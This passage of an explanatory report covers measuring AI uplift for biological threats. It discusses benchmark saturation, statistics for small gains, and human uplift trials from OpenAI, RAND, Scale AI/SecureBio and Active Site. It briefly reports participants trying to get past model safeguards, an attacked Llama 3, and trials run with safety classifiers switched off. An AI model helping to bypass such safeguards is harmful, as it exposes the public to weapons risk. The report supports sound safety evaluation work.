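A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated and that VCT was not. Automatically marked question sets of this kind made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Ho and Berg argue that low scores on these tests are more informative than high ones. A model that fails textbook questions probably adds little risk, but one that passes may or may not be able to guide a novice through real laboratory work. They concluded that the tests neither provided strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to make biological weapons nor ruled it out, so they largely supported Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

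Scores have continued to rise. When Ho and Berg wrote, the best VCT score was 43.8%, from o3. The version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April 2026 scored 52.0%, higher than any of the human experts who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore all the experts. SecureBio now publishes its results on a dashboard, partly to detect saturation, and reports there that leading models have passed the expert baselines and are still improving.

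A model can beat the experts on a test without saturating it. A score of 52% on VCT leaves almost half of the marks available, unless a large share of the answer key is wrong. Ho and Berg made this point about Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which had called VCT saturated because the model exceeded the expert score. Measuring uplift requires room above the free baseline model's score, and a test can have plenty even after the best closed models have overtaken every expert.

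A test can also contain useful questions even when its total score makes it look too easy for current models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report published in August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many questions no longer give any information about current models, but that a harder group still distinguishes between them. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers believe are relevant to real-world risk.

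This method uses the answers of many models to determine which questions are hard, so one model's bad luck or peculiar gaps have less influence than when questions are filtered against a single weak model. It still can't show that a hard question matters to an attacker. A question about an obscure detail might separate strong models from weak ones very well but not help anyone trying to cause harm, so experts still have to judge which of the remaining questions are hazardous.

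## How to judge a small gain over a high baseline

Suppose the hundred questions in the example have passed these checks, and experts have marked both models' answers to the same standard. The free model answers 78 correctly, and the safeguarded model, under attack, answers 85 correctly. The 7-point gain could still be due to chance, and even a real gain of that size could help an attacker a great deal or hardly at all.

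### Four measures of the same gain

Evaluators can express the gain in at least four ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 85 − 78 | 7 points | How many more answers does the attacker get per hundred questions? |
| Risk ratio | 85 / 78 | 1.09 | How many times as many answers does the attacker get? |
| Odds ratio | (85/15) / (78/22) | 1.60 | By what factor do the odds of getting an answer rise? |
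| Share of headroom closed | 7 / 22 | 32% | How much of the free model's shortfall does the new model make up? |

The odds are the number of successes for each failure, about 3.5 for the free model and 5.7 for the safeguarded one. Readers who mistake the odds ratio for a risk ratio will think the attacker gets 60% more answers, when the increase is 9%. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook that this mistake is quite common in published studies and exaggerates effects most when the outcome is frequent.

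The risk ratio has a different weakness at a high baseline. The free model answers 78 of the 100 questions correctly, so the ratio can't exceed 100/78, or 1.28. Counting failures avoids this limit. The free model fails 22 questions and the safeguarded model fails 15, a 32% reduction, which is equal to the share of headroom closed. Cochrane's rule of thumb is to measure the less common outcome, which is failure on a test with a high baseline.

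A ratio means little without its base rate. Suppose the free model answers only 5% of the questions on a harder test, and the odds ratio is again 1.60. The odds rise from 0.053 to 0.084, a success rate of about 7.8%. The risk ratio is 1.55 instead of 1.09, yet the attacker gains less than 3 points. A constant risk ratio of 1.09 would give a new rate of 5.4%, a constant difference would give 12%, and a constant share of headroom would give 35%. Evaluators therefore can't use the gain over a 78% baseline to predict the gain over a 5% baseline without assuming that one of these measures stays the same.

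Medical researchers have the same problem when they report trials. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for reports of randomised trials, calls for both an absolute effect (such as the difference) and a relative one (such as the risk ratio), each with a confidence interval. It notes that doctors and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure. A related guideline, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, adds that relative effects are generally more stable across baselines, which is a good reason to keep reporting them. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials followed the advice to report both. AI evaluators can meet most of the requirement by publishing both raw scores, since readers can calculate all four measures from them.

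### Whether the gain could be chance

The hundred questions are a sample of those an attacker might ask, and a different hundred would have produced different scores. The simplest way to allow for this is to treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between samples, is then

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.055

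A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the gain is 7 points plus or minus 11. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 18.

This calculation does not account for both models having answered the same questions. A sample with many hard questions lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less than it would if each model had its own sample. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the differences question by question. The comparison becomes more precise as the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions increases.

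To do this, testers count the questions gained, which only the safeguarded model answered, and the questions lost, which only the free model answered. Suppose that 12 were gained and 5 lost, while both models answered 73 and both missed 10. The standard error falls to

√((0.12 + 0.05 − 0.07²) / 100) ≈ 0.041

and the interval narrows to between −1 and 15 points. The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired results, sets aside the 83 questions on which the models agree. It then asks how often a fair coin would split the other 17 at least as unevenly as 12 to 5. The answer is 14% of the time (p = 0.14), so the result falls short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

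The totals of 78 and 85 are compatible with many other splits, and the strength of the evidence depends on which one occurred.

| Gained | Lost | 95% interval for the gain | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 2 to 12 points | 0.016 |
| 12 | 5 | −1 to 15 points | 0.14 |
| 19 | 12 | −4 to 18 points | 0.28 |

The last row is about what we would expect if the two models' successes were unrelated, so pairing barely helps. The first row is statistically significant, but p would have risen to 0.07 if the safeguarded model had missed one more question that the free model answered. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which compares models on medical questions, also warns that a significant result can rest on a handful of items.

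The intervals are also approximate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such intervals usually understate the uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The exact McNemar test avoids the approximation but, like the intervals, assumes the judge's verdicts are correct. Wan and colleagues used it to compare the attacked version of Llama 3 with the version without refusals. The difference was highly significant with each of the eight judges, but its size ranged from 58 to 91 points across them.

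A p-value of 0.14 does not show that the gain is zero, because the interval extends to 15 points. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* makes this point about medical trials, where a nonsignificant result often doesn't rule out an important difference. A developer who reported "no significant uplift" from this test would be correct about the statistics but might well mislead readers.

### How many questions would settle it

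Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions a paired comparison needs. If g is the share of questions gained and l the share lost, it becomes

n = 7.85 × [g + l − (g − l)²] / (g − l)²

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size at the 5% significance level. With g = 0.12 and l = 0.05, the test needs about 265 questions. If each model answered a different set of questions, each set would need about 480. With only 100 shared questions, and models that disagree about as often, testers can reliably detect only gains of about 11 points or more.

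Those 265 questions would usually be enough to show that some gain exists, but not to measure it precisely. Narrowing the interval to 2 points in each direction would take about 1,600 questions. Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, a test needs roughly 1,000 questions just to detect a 3-point difference.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. If a test has ten scenarios with ten questions on each, a model that misunderstands one scenario may miss all ten of its questions, so the test provides less information than 100 independent questions would. Kotawala gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with about 12,000 questions. Two models differed by 6.6 points, almost the same gap as in our example. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect it. But the gap was concentrated in certain subjects, and after allowing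 for this, Kotawala estimated that 13,621 questions were needed, more than the test contains.

Hazardous questions are expensive because experts have to write and check them. Testers can get more precise results from a small set by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In one of Miller's examples, asking each of 198 questions ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repetition reduces the random variation in the models' answers but not the variation from the choice of questions. It also can't correct for a biased choice, such as when experts write about the topics they know best instead of the ones attackers struggle with.

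### Which questions the attacker gained

The net gain of 7 can understate the uplift, because an attacker with both models can still use the free one for the 5 questions that only the free model answered correctly. An attacker who always trusts the safeguarded model gets 85 correct answers, an uplift of 7 points over the free model. An attacker who can recognise the right answer whenever the models disagree gets 90, an uplift of 12 points. A novice who often picks the wrong answer could do worse than either.

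Some of the 12 may be due to luck, so testers should run the free model on all 12 again. Only the ones it keeps missing are good evidence that the safeguarded model adds something.

Experts then need to read the questions behind the gain. Seven of them might test the same fact in different words, or background that the attacker could do without, while one might cover a step that had stopped the attacker from finishing the task. Each question counts equally toward the score, so the score alone can't show which case applies.

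A small gain at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a whole task. Suppose a task has ten necessary steps, and success at one step has no effect on the chance of success at another. The chance of completing the task is then the product of the ten chances. If each step succeeds with probability 0.90, the attacker completes the task 0.90¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. If a gain of 5 percentage points raises that probability to 0.95, the attacker completes the task 60% of the time, a gain of 25 points.

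The risk ratio compounds in the same way. If the scores in the example were the chances of success at each of ten steps, the chance of completing the whole task would rise from 0.78¹⁰, about 8%, to 0.85¹⁰, about 20%. The small ratio of 1.09 for one question would become 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.4, for the whole task.

A model that scores 78 out of 100 may answer the same 78 questions correctly every time and the other 22 never, rather than having a 78% chance at every question. If an attacker needs a step that is among those 22 and has no other way past it, the chance of completing the task is zero. Suppose a task has ten steps, nine with a 0.95 chance of success and one with no chance. Making the nine certain would still leave the chance of completion at 0, but raising the blocked step to 0.5 would lift it to 0.5 × 0.95⁹, or 32%. That improvement would add at most one point to the test score.

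To establish whether such a gain is real, testers should put the one important question to both models many times rather than add questions on other subjects. If the free model fails all of 50 independent tries, its chance of success per try is probably below 6%. If the safeguarded model succeeds in 25 of 50, the difference on this question is beyond reasonable doubt, even though the overall comparison between the two models remains uncertain. Testers should choose the question because experts consider it a bottleneck, and confirm the result with new tries, since the largest difference among a hundred questions is often due to luck.

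### When the steps are not independent

The multi-step calculation is reliable only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, fail at a roughly constant rate as they work. Doubling the length of a task would then square the probability of success, as it does in the ten-step example. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish a decline either. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

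Observed completion rates for a chain of tasks can be well above the product of the success rates on its separate steps. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of ordinary software tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single tasks. If failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of chains of twenty, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the marking, which does not check every intermediate step. The benchmark's designers think the rest arises because a model that handles the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later parts too.

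A small gain per step has less effect on completing the whole task when success is correlated across steps. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at every step and the other half have a 0.80 chance at each. The average chance per step is 0.90, but 55% of attackers complete a ten-step task, compared with 35% if every attacker had a 0.90 chance at each step independently. If a new model raises the weaker half's chance to 0.90 per step, the average becomes 0.95 and completion rises to 67%. That gain of 12 points is about half the 25 points expected under independence.

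The ability to notice and repair mistakes also matters. If an attacker could detect every failed step and independently retry it once, a 0.90 chance of success at a step would become 0.99. The completion rate would be 90% before the improvement and 98% after it. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes, and a single early slip was often enough to make the run fail. A second try may also not be independent of the first. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, in which repeated runs of the same task by the same agent all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

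The assumption can also fail in ways that make long tasks harder than the separate steps suggest. Zhao gave two open models generated problems to solve step by step, then doubled the number of steps. In all four experiments, the models became less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of material in the prompt. A model that answers a short question correctly may therefore do worse when the same question is part of a long task.

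None of these studies measured people carrying out hazardous work, so we can't use them to correct the figures in the example. They show that the increase from 35% to 60% could overstate or understate the effect on a whole task. To measure that effect, an evaluator has to test the whole task, or at least long stretches of it.

### What 22 points of headroom can show

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. If a developer said that a gain of 25 points would rule it in, but the test had only 22 points of headroom, no model could gain that much, so every model would pass.

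Small differences near the top of a scale can also represent fairly large differences in ability. If the new model's advantage is a constant odds ratio of 1.60, it gains 11.5 percentage points where the baseline is 50%, 7 points at 78%, and less than 2 points at 95%. A tester who looked only at these differences would think the advantage had almost vanished on the easiest test, even though it hadn't changed.

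*APIFlow-Bench* shows a similar effect in real data. It ran 19 models five times on each task. When a task counted as passed if any attempt succeeded, the models scored between 85% and 92%, a spread of 7 points. When all five attempts had to succeed, they scored between 42% and 86%, a spread of 44 points. The lenient rule raised every model's score towards 100% and hid large differences in reliability. Those differences matter to an attacker who has only one chance, though they may not matter to one who can safely retry.

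In the example, the safeguarded model scored 85 out of 100, so the ceiling did not stop it from scoring higher. That is some evidence that the gain on questions of this kind is moderate. The evidence is weaker if the model refused some of the 15 questions it missed, or if some questions have faulty answer keys. Suppose experts find errors in the keys for 10 of the 22 questions the free model missed, and both models had actually answered those 10 correctly. The true headroom would be 12 points, and the safeguarded model would have gained 7 of those points, or 58% of the headroom instead of 32%.

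The test also provides little evidence about performance on harder problems. Two models that score 78 and 85 on basic questions might score 5 and 60 on advanced ones, and only harder questions can reveal a gap that large. A small difference at a high baseline is therefore weak evidence that the uplift is small.

### Conditions for reading a small gain

A small gain is meaningful if it appears again when the test is repeated and gives the attacker something they lacked. One more correct answer can be enough if it covers a step that had blocked the whole task and that the attacker could not have completed with the free model, a search engine or a colleague. A small gain spread over many steps can also matter if the task needs all of them and the attacker can't easily fix mistakes. In both cases the attacker must be able to do the rest of the task, because an answer about one step is little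 help to someone stuck at another.

A gain can be statistically significant and still make no practical difference. With 2,000 independent questions and the same proportions gained and lost, the interval would run from about 5 to 9 points, so chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. But if the gained questions were all textbook definitions, the attacker would be no closer to causing harm. To conclude this with confidence, evaluators need a test that includes the difficult steps, with baseline scores on those steps low enough for a better model to improve on them.

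A result is uninformative when it is compatible with both no gain and an important one. The result in the example is uninformative if we know only that 12 questions were gained, 5 were lost and the free model had already answered 78. The cheapest next step is to have experts read the 12 gained questions and to run both models on them again. If none of the 12 matters to an attacker, a larger set of similar questions would mostly measure an unimportant gain more precisely, and the money would be better spent on harder questions.

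## Trials with people on written and computer tasks

The scores of 78 and 85 don't measure how well a person does when using the model. That person may get less out of the model than the testers did, or may do better by asking follow-up questions, comparing several models and checking the answers elsewhere.

A model's score on a test can be higher or lower than what its users achieve, so researchers have to test the users too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and access to leading models. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a general test at the limits of expert knowledge, the novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

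### How a trial works

OpenAI ran an early human uplift trial that compared people with and without GPT-4. Its report, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), gives enough detail to follow the trial from start to finish.

Researchers first decide what kind of attacker the trial should represent, then recruit people who resemble that attacker. OpenAI, for example, recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had to pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement, because the trial could teach them dangerous things.

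The number of people a trial needs depends on the smallest gain that would matter. Suppose each person attempts one task, and the researchers want to detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 17%. They need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, which is the usual standard, and about 170 for a 95% chance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95%, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They also recommend registering the plan before collecting data, so that nobody can choose the most convenient analysis afterwards.

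Next, the researchers assign people to the two groups at random. OpenAI did this separately for the biologists and the students, with 25 people in each of the four groups. The control groups could use the internet and whatever they already knew. The other groups also had GPT-4 and training in how to use it.

All the participants then attempt the same tasks. OpenAI's participants had five hours for five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. Participants did the tasks in random order, so that practice wouldn't consistently raise scores on the later stages.

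Experts mark the answers without knowing who had the model. OpenAI used a detailed marking scheme, and a second expert confirmed the first one's marks. Blinding can fail if the answers reveal who had the model. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, responses from people with models were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. Researchers can check for this problem by asking the markers to guess each writer's group, or avoid it by using questions with a fixed answer key.

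Finally, the researchers compare the groups as originally assigned, including people who had the model but never opened it. Some of OpenAI's participants ignored GPT-4. If a model raises success by 20 percentage points among those who use it, but only half do, the measured uplift from having access will be 10 points. Dropping the non-users would not fix this, because people who choose to use a model may differ in skill or effort from those who don't, and random assignment would no longer make the groups comparable.

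### The first trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial that the research institute RAND ran with models from the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Twelve teams had three members each and covered four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a model. The other three teams all had models and had different mixes of experience. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

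Eight experts rated each plan's biological and operational feasibility from 1 to 9. The viability score was the geometric mean of the two ratings, which is the square root of their product. A plan rated 9 for biology and 1 for operations scores 3, compared with 5 under an ordinary average. The geometric mean makes sense for attacks that fail if either part fails.

Among the twelve main teams, those with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and those with the other scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could help with. That is a strong conclusion to draw from four internet-only teams. The researchers thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably affected the scores much more than model access did, and a trial this small can't separate a moderate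 uplift from those differences.

OpenAI's trial was larger but less conclusive. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards, so the two figures don't show that experts benefit more.

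With 25 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more on any one measure. OpenAI also made many comparisons, across tasks and kinds of score, and used the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for significance as the number of comparisons grows. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome. The finding of "not significant" therefore depended on a correction designed to prevent false positives, even though the trial was meant to warn of danger. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to report results with and without such corrections.

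They also recommend an equivalence test for anyone who wants to claim that a model is safe. The researchers set a limit in advance, below which a gain is too small to matter, and must then show that the plausible range of gains lies below it. If OpenAI had set the limit at 1 point out of 10, the biologists' result would almost certainly have failed, because the estimate of 0.88 was close to the limit and its margin of error was wide.

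Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either trial as conclusive. Both are also far out of date as evidence about AI. They are still useful for the baseline, since OpenAI found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice were already easy to find online, and suggested that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to hold attackers back.

### Novices with several models

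Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, ran a much longer trial with stronger models. They recruited two groups of novices. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked on written questions over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on coding and design tasks, usually one each.

The tasks came from eight benchmarks. Six were sets of questions, including the virology troubleshooting test VCT and a similar test on human pathogens. The other two required longer work, such as writing code for simulated laboratory equipment. The time limit ranged from 1.5 hours for a VCT question to 13 hours for the longest task.

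People in the control condition could search the web but had to switch off AI-written answers. People in the other condition could also use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, several Claude models and a tool that writes research reports. They could ask several models the same question and compare the answers, as a real attacker could.

The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
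|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human pathogens test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the long virology task, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suggest that this left participants to read the right literature rather than search for it, which the control group could do about as well. If they are right, much of the models' value on this task would have been in finding the paper, and a control group with a good reading list would need models much less. The evidence is weak, though, because only about 15 people attempted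 the task and their instructions left out a required section.

### What the 4.16 means

Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall result by saying that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). In the detailed results, they label that interval as being for an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was approximately 5% without models and over 17% with them.

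We can confirm by arithmetic that 4.16 is a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. If 4.16 were a ratio of accuracies, the novices with models would have reached about 21%. Their accuracy was therefore about three and a half times the control group's, and "4.16 times more accurate" overstates the gain. If we hold the control group at 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%.

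The correction doesn't change the main finding, because even the lower end more than doubles the novices' accuracy. But it matters when comparing the figure with other trials, some of which report ratios of scores. The adjusted accuracies are also lower than most of the raw scores in the table, probably because they describe a typical person on a typical question, while a few high-scoring people or questions can pull a raw average well above that.

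### Experts and models alone

Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts who worked without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The novices scored 27.7% on VCT, compared with 22.2% for expert virologists, and 41.3% on the human pathogens test, compared with 31.0% for experts. The experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%.

The novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30, which favours the novices in the comparison. Extra time can't explain the whole result, since novices without models had the same limit and scored only 5.1% on VCT. But the scores don't show that a novice with a model would beat an expert given the same time, or that the novice could replace the expert in a laboratory, where much of the work is practical.

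The best model alone usually scored higher than the novices who used models. On LAB-Bench, for example, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. Many novices would have done better by copying a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and that about half of the participants with models expressed uncertainty about which model to believe. A trial with more practised users might therefore find a larger uplift from the same models.

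Participants were also often wrong when they said they were certain. When novices with models reported 100% confidence, their average accuracy was only about 45%, compared with 35% for equally confident people without models. A benchmark score reflects the number of correct answers, but not the months someone might waste acting on a wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models didn't indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. A language model produced this figure by reading the participants' notes, so it counts people who didn't mention a problem. Some of them may have met refusals without noting them, and others may have asked nothing that the models were trained to refuse. The figure is good evidence that safeguards rarely hindered participants on these test questions, but it doesn't show how the models would respond to open requests for help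 with a weapon.

### Weaknesses of the design

The ten people who answered the written questions alternated, doing one task with models and the next without, instead of being randomly assigned to a condition. Each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in ability between people can't produce the gap between scores with and without models. However, someone who knows that the next task will be without models can choose an easier question or put in less effort. Biology learned from a model on one task may also help on the next, which would raise the control scores and make the uplift look smaller.

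The researchers limited the choice of questions by sending people to whichever benchmark had the fewest completed tasks. They also assigned the 47 technical participants at random, and that group showed the largest gap, on the DNA fragments task. Alternation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the uplift. A more serious limit is that all the answers to the written questions came from just ten people. Hundreds of answers can give a precise estimate for those ten, but a different ten might have had more or less trouble with the models.

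Participants knew whether they had access to a model, because no placebo exists for a chatbot. Those without access may have felt disadvantaged and given up early, especially as they could stop whenever they decided they were making no progress. Most of those working on the written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers point out that this gave participants little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist as a determined attacker would. More effort might have raised both groups' scores, so the effect on uplift is hard to predict.

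A few participants found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look up LAB-Bench answers. If anyone in the control group looked up answers anyway, that would have raised the baseline and reduced the measured uplift. The models may also have seen the published questions in training, which could have raised their scores. Neither problem is known to affect the VCT and human pathogens results, which are among the strongest in the trial.

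The control group had no AI, so the result measures what several mid-2025 models together added to web search. A developer deciding whether to release one new model would need a third group with access to the best free model but not the new one.

### Threats to every trial, and their remedies

Many of these problems affect the whole field. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running human uplift trials in biology, cybersecurity, law and other subjects. The trials they discussed had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

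**Contamination** occurs when people in the control group use AI. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. AI is easy to reach from a browser, and search engines now include it. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 5% to 17%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate will then be 7.4%, and the measured uplift will be 9.6 points instead of 12.

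The interviewees suggested giving participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites on the network and keeping the two groups apart. They also proposed an amnesty after the trial, so that participants could admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. The biologists in OpenAI's trial worked under supervision, without their phones. Strict controls create another problem, because most people no longer use an internet without AI. Paskov and colleagues report proposals for standard sets of control resources, and for each trial to state which earlier technology it uses as a baseline.

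**Changes to the model** can happen without warning when researchers use it through a company's service. One interviewee noticed that the same model had started refusing more requests, and could no longer access the earlier version. If an update halfway through a trial cut the uplift from 12 points to 4, the measured uplift would be about 8, which is wrong for both versions. To prevent this, researchers need developers to guarantee access to a fixed version until the trial ends. Zhang and colleagues chose to add Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through their trial, and found no significant effect on the results, perhaps because only 11% of participants used it.

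**Participants who differ from attackers** are the hardest problem. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, and paid volunteers may have less motivation, less time and more respect for the rules. Paskov and colleagues suggest analysing different kinds of participants separately and reweighting the results towards the population of interest. This works for measurable characteristics, such as education, but it can't account for motives that none of the volunteers had. The interviewees also recommended studying gradual product releases, in which some customers get access before others. That could work well for measuring office productivity but is much less promising for rare and secret crimes.

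The tasks are substitutes too, because it would be unethical to have volunteers build a weapon. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on the others. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on related tasks, and suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25. That is a low bar, because a safe task that barely met it would account for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other task, and so would be weak evidence about uplift on the dangerous one.

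**Skill with AI** varies between people and grows over time. If the more skilled users happen to be in the group with the model, the trial will overstate the uplift for everyone else. Researchers can prevent this by measuring skill beforehand, sorting people into bands and assigning them at random within each band. They can also train everyone, as OpenAI did, though a few hours of training may not be enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that in the 2025 laboratory trial, people who used the models more did not do better, even after four hours of training.

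How much training participants should get depends on what the trial is meant to estimate. A trial with untrained people estimates what the public can do with a model now. A developer who can't recall a model after release also needs to know what people will do with it in two years, when they have had more practice. One interviewee complained that readers often confuse the two. Running the trial with both trained and untrained groups would estimate both, but would require recruiting more people.

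**Missing details** make many of developers' own trials hard to judge. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published evaluations of people using models for harmful tasks. Four give no sample size, and only OpenAI's 2024 trial released its data. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees could not tell from developers' reports whether participants had a day or a week. Some secrecy is reasonable when the tasks are dangerous, so the interviewees proposed publishing the design and showing the sensitive material only to vetted reviewers. Knowing the trial's length, the number of people and each group's resources would rarely help an attacker.

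**Ageing results** are unavoidable when a trial takes months and developers release new models in the meantime. Repeating a benchmark on a new model is quick, but repeating a trial means recruiting new people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crossed a danger threshold. This method needs many comparable trials, and the existing ones differ in their tasks, participants and baselines. It also assumes that users' results will keep improving at the same rate as model scores rise. The gap between novices and models working alone is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

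## Trials with people in the laboratory

On written questions, novices with models did much better than novices with only the internet. Laboratory work also takes physical skill, and a mistake may not show for days, so researchers have to test separately whether the advantage lasts when people handle cells and DNA. Such trials are rare, and according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, earlier public studies of hands-on work had at most ten participants or lasted only a short time.

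### The Active Site trial

That paper reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

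The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the safety classifiers off. For the second group, the researchers blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries. Four people in that group later reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

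Participants attempted five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring a quantity of RNA. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically separate. Participants got a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

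Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. The table shows the success rates, their ratio, and the ratio's 95% confidence interval.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting (measuring liquids) | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
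| Molecular cloning (assembling DNA) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Four people with models and five people without them completed the core tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and the model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture success rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This comparison is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because it excludes people after random assignment and is one of several that the researchers made without correcting for multiple comparisons.

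### What forecasters expected

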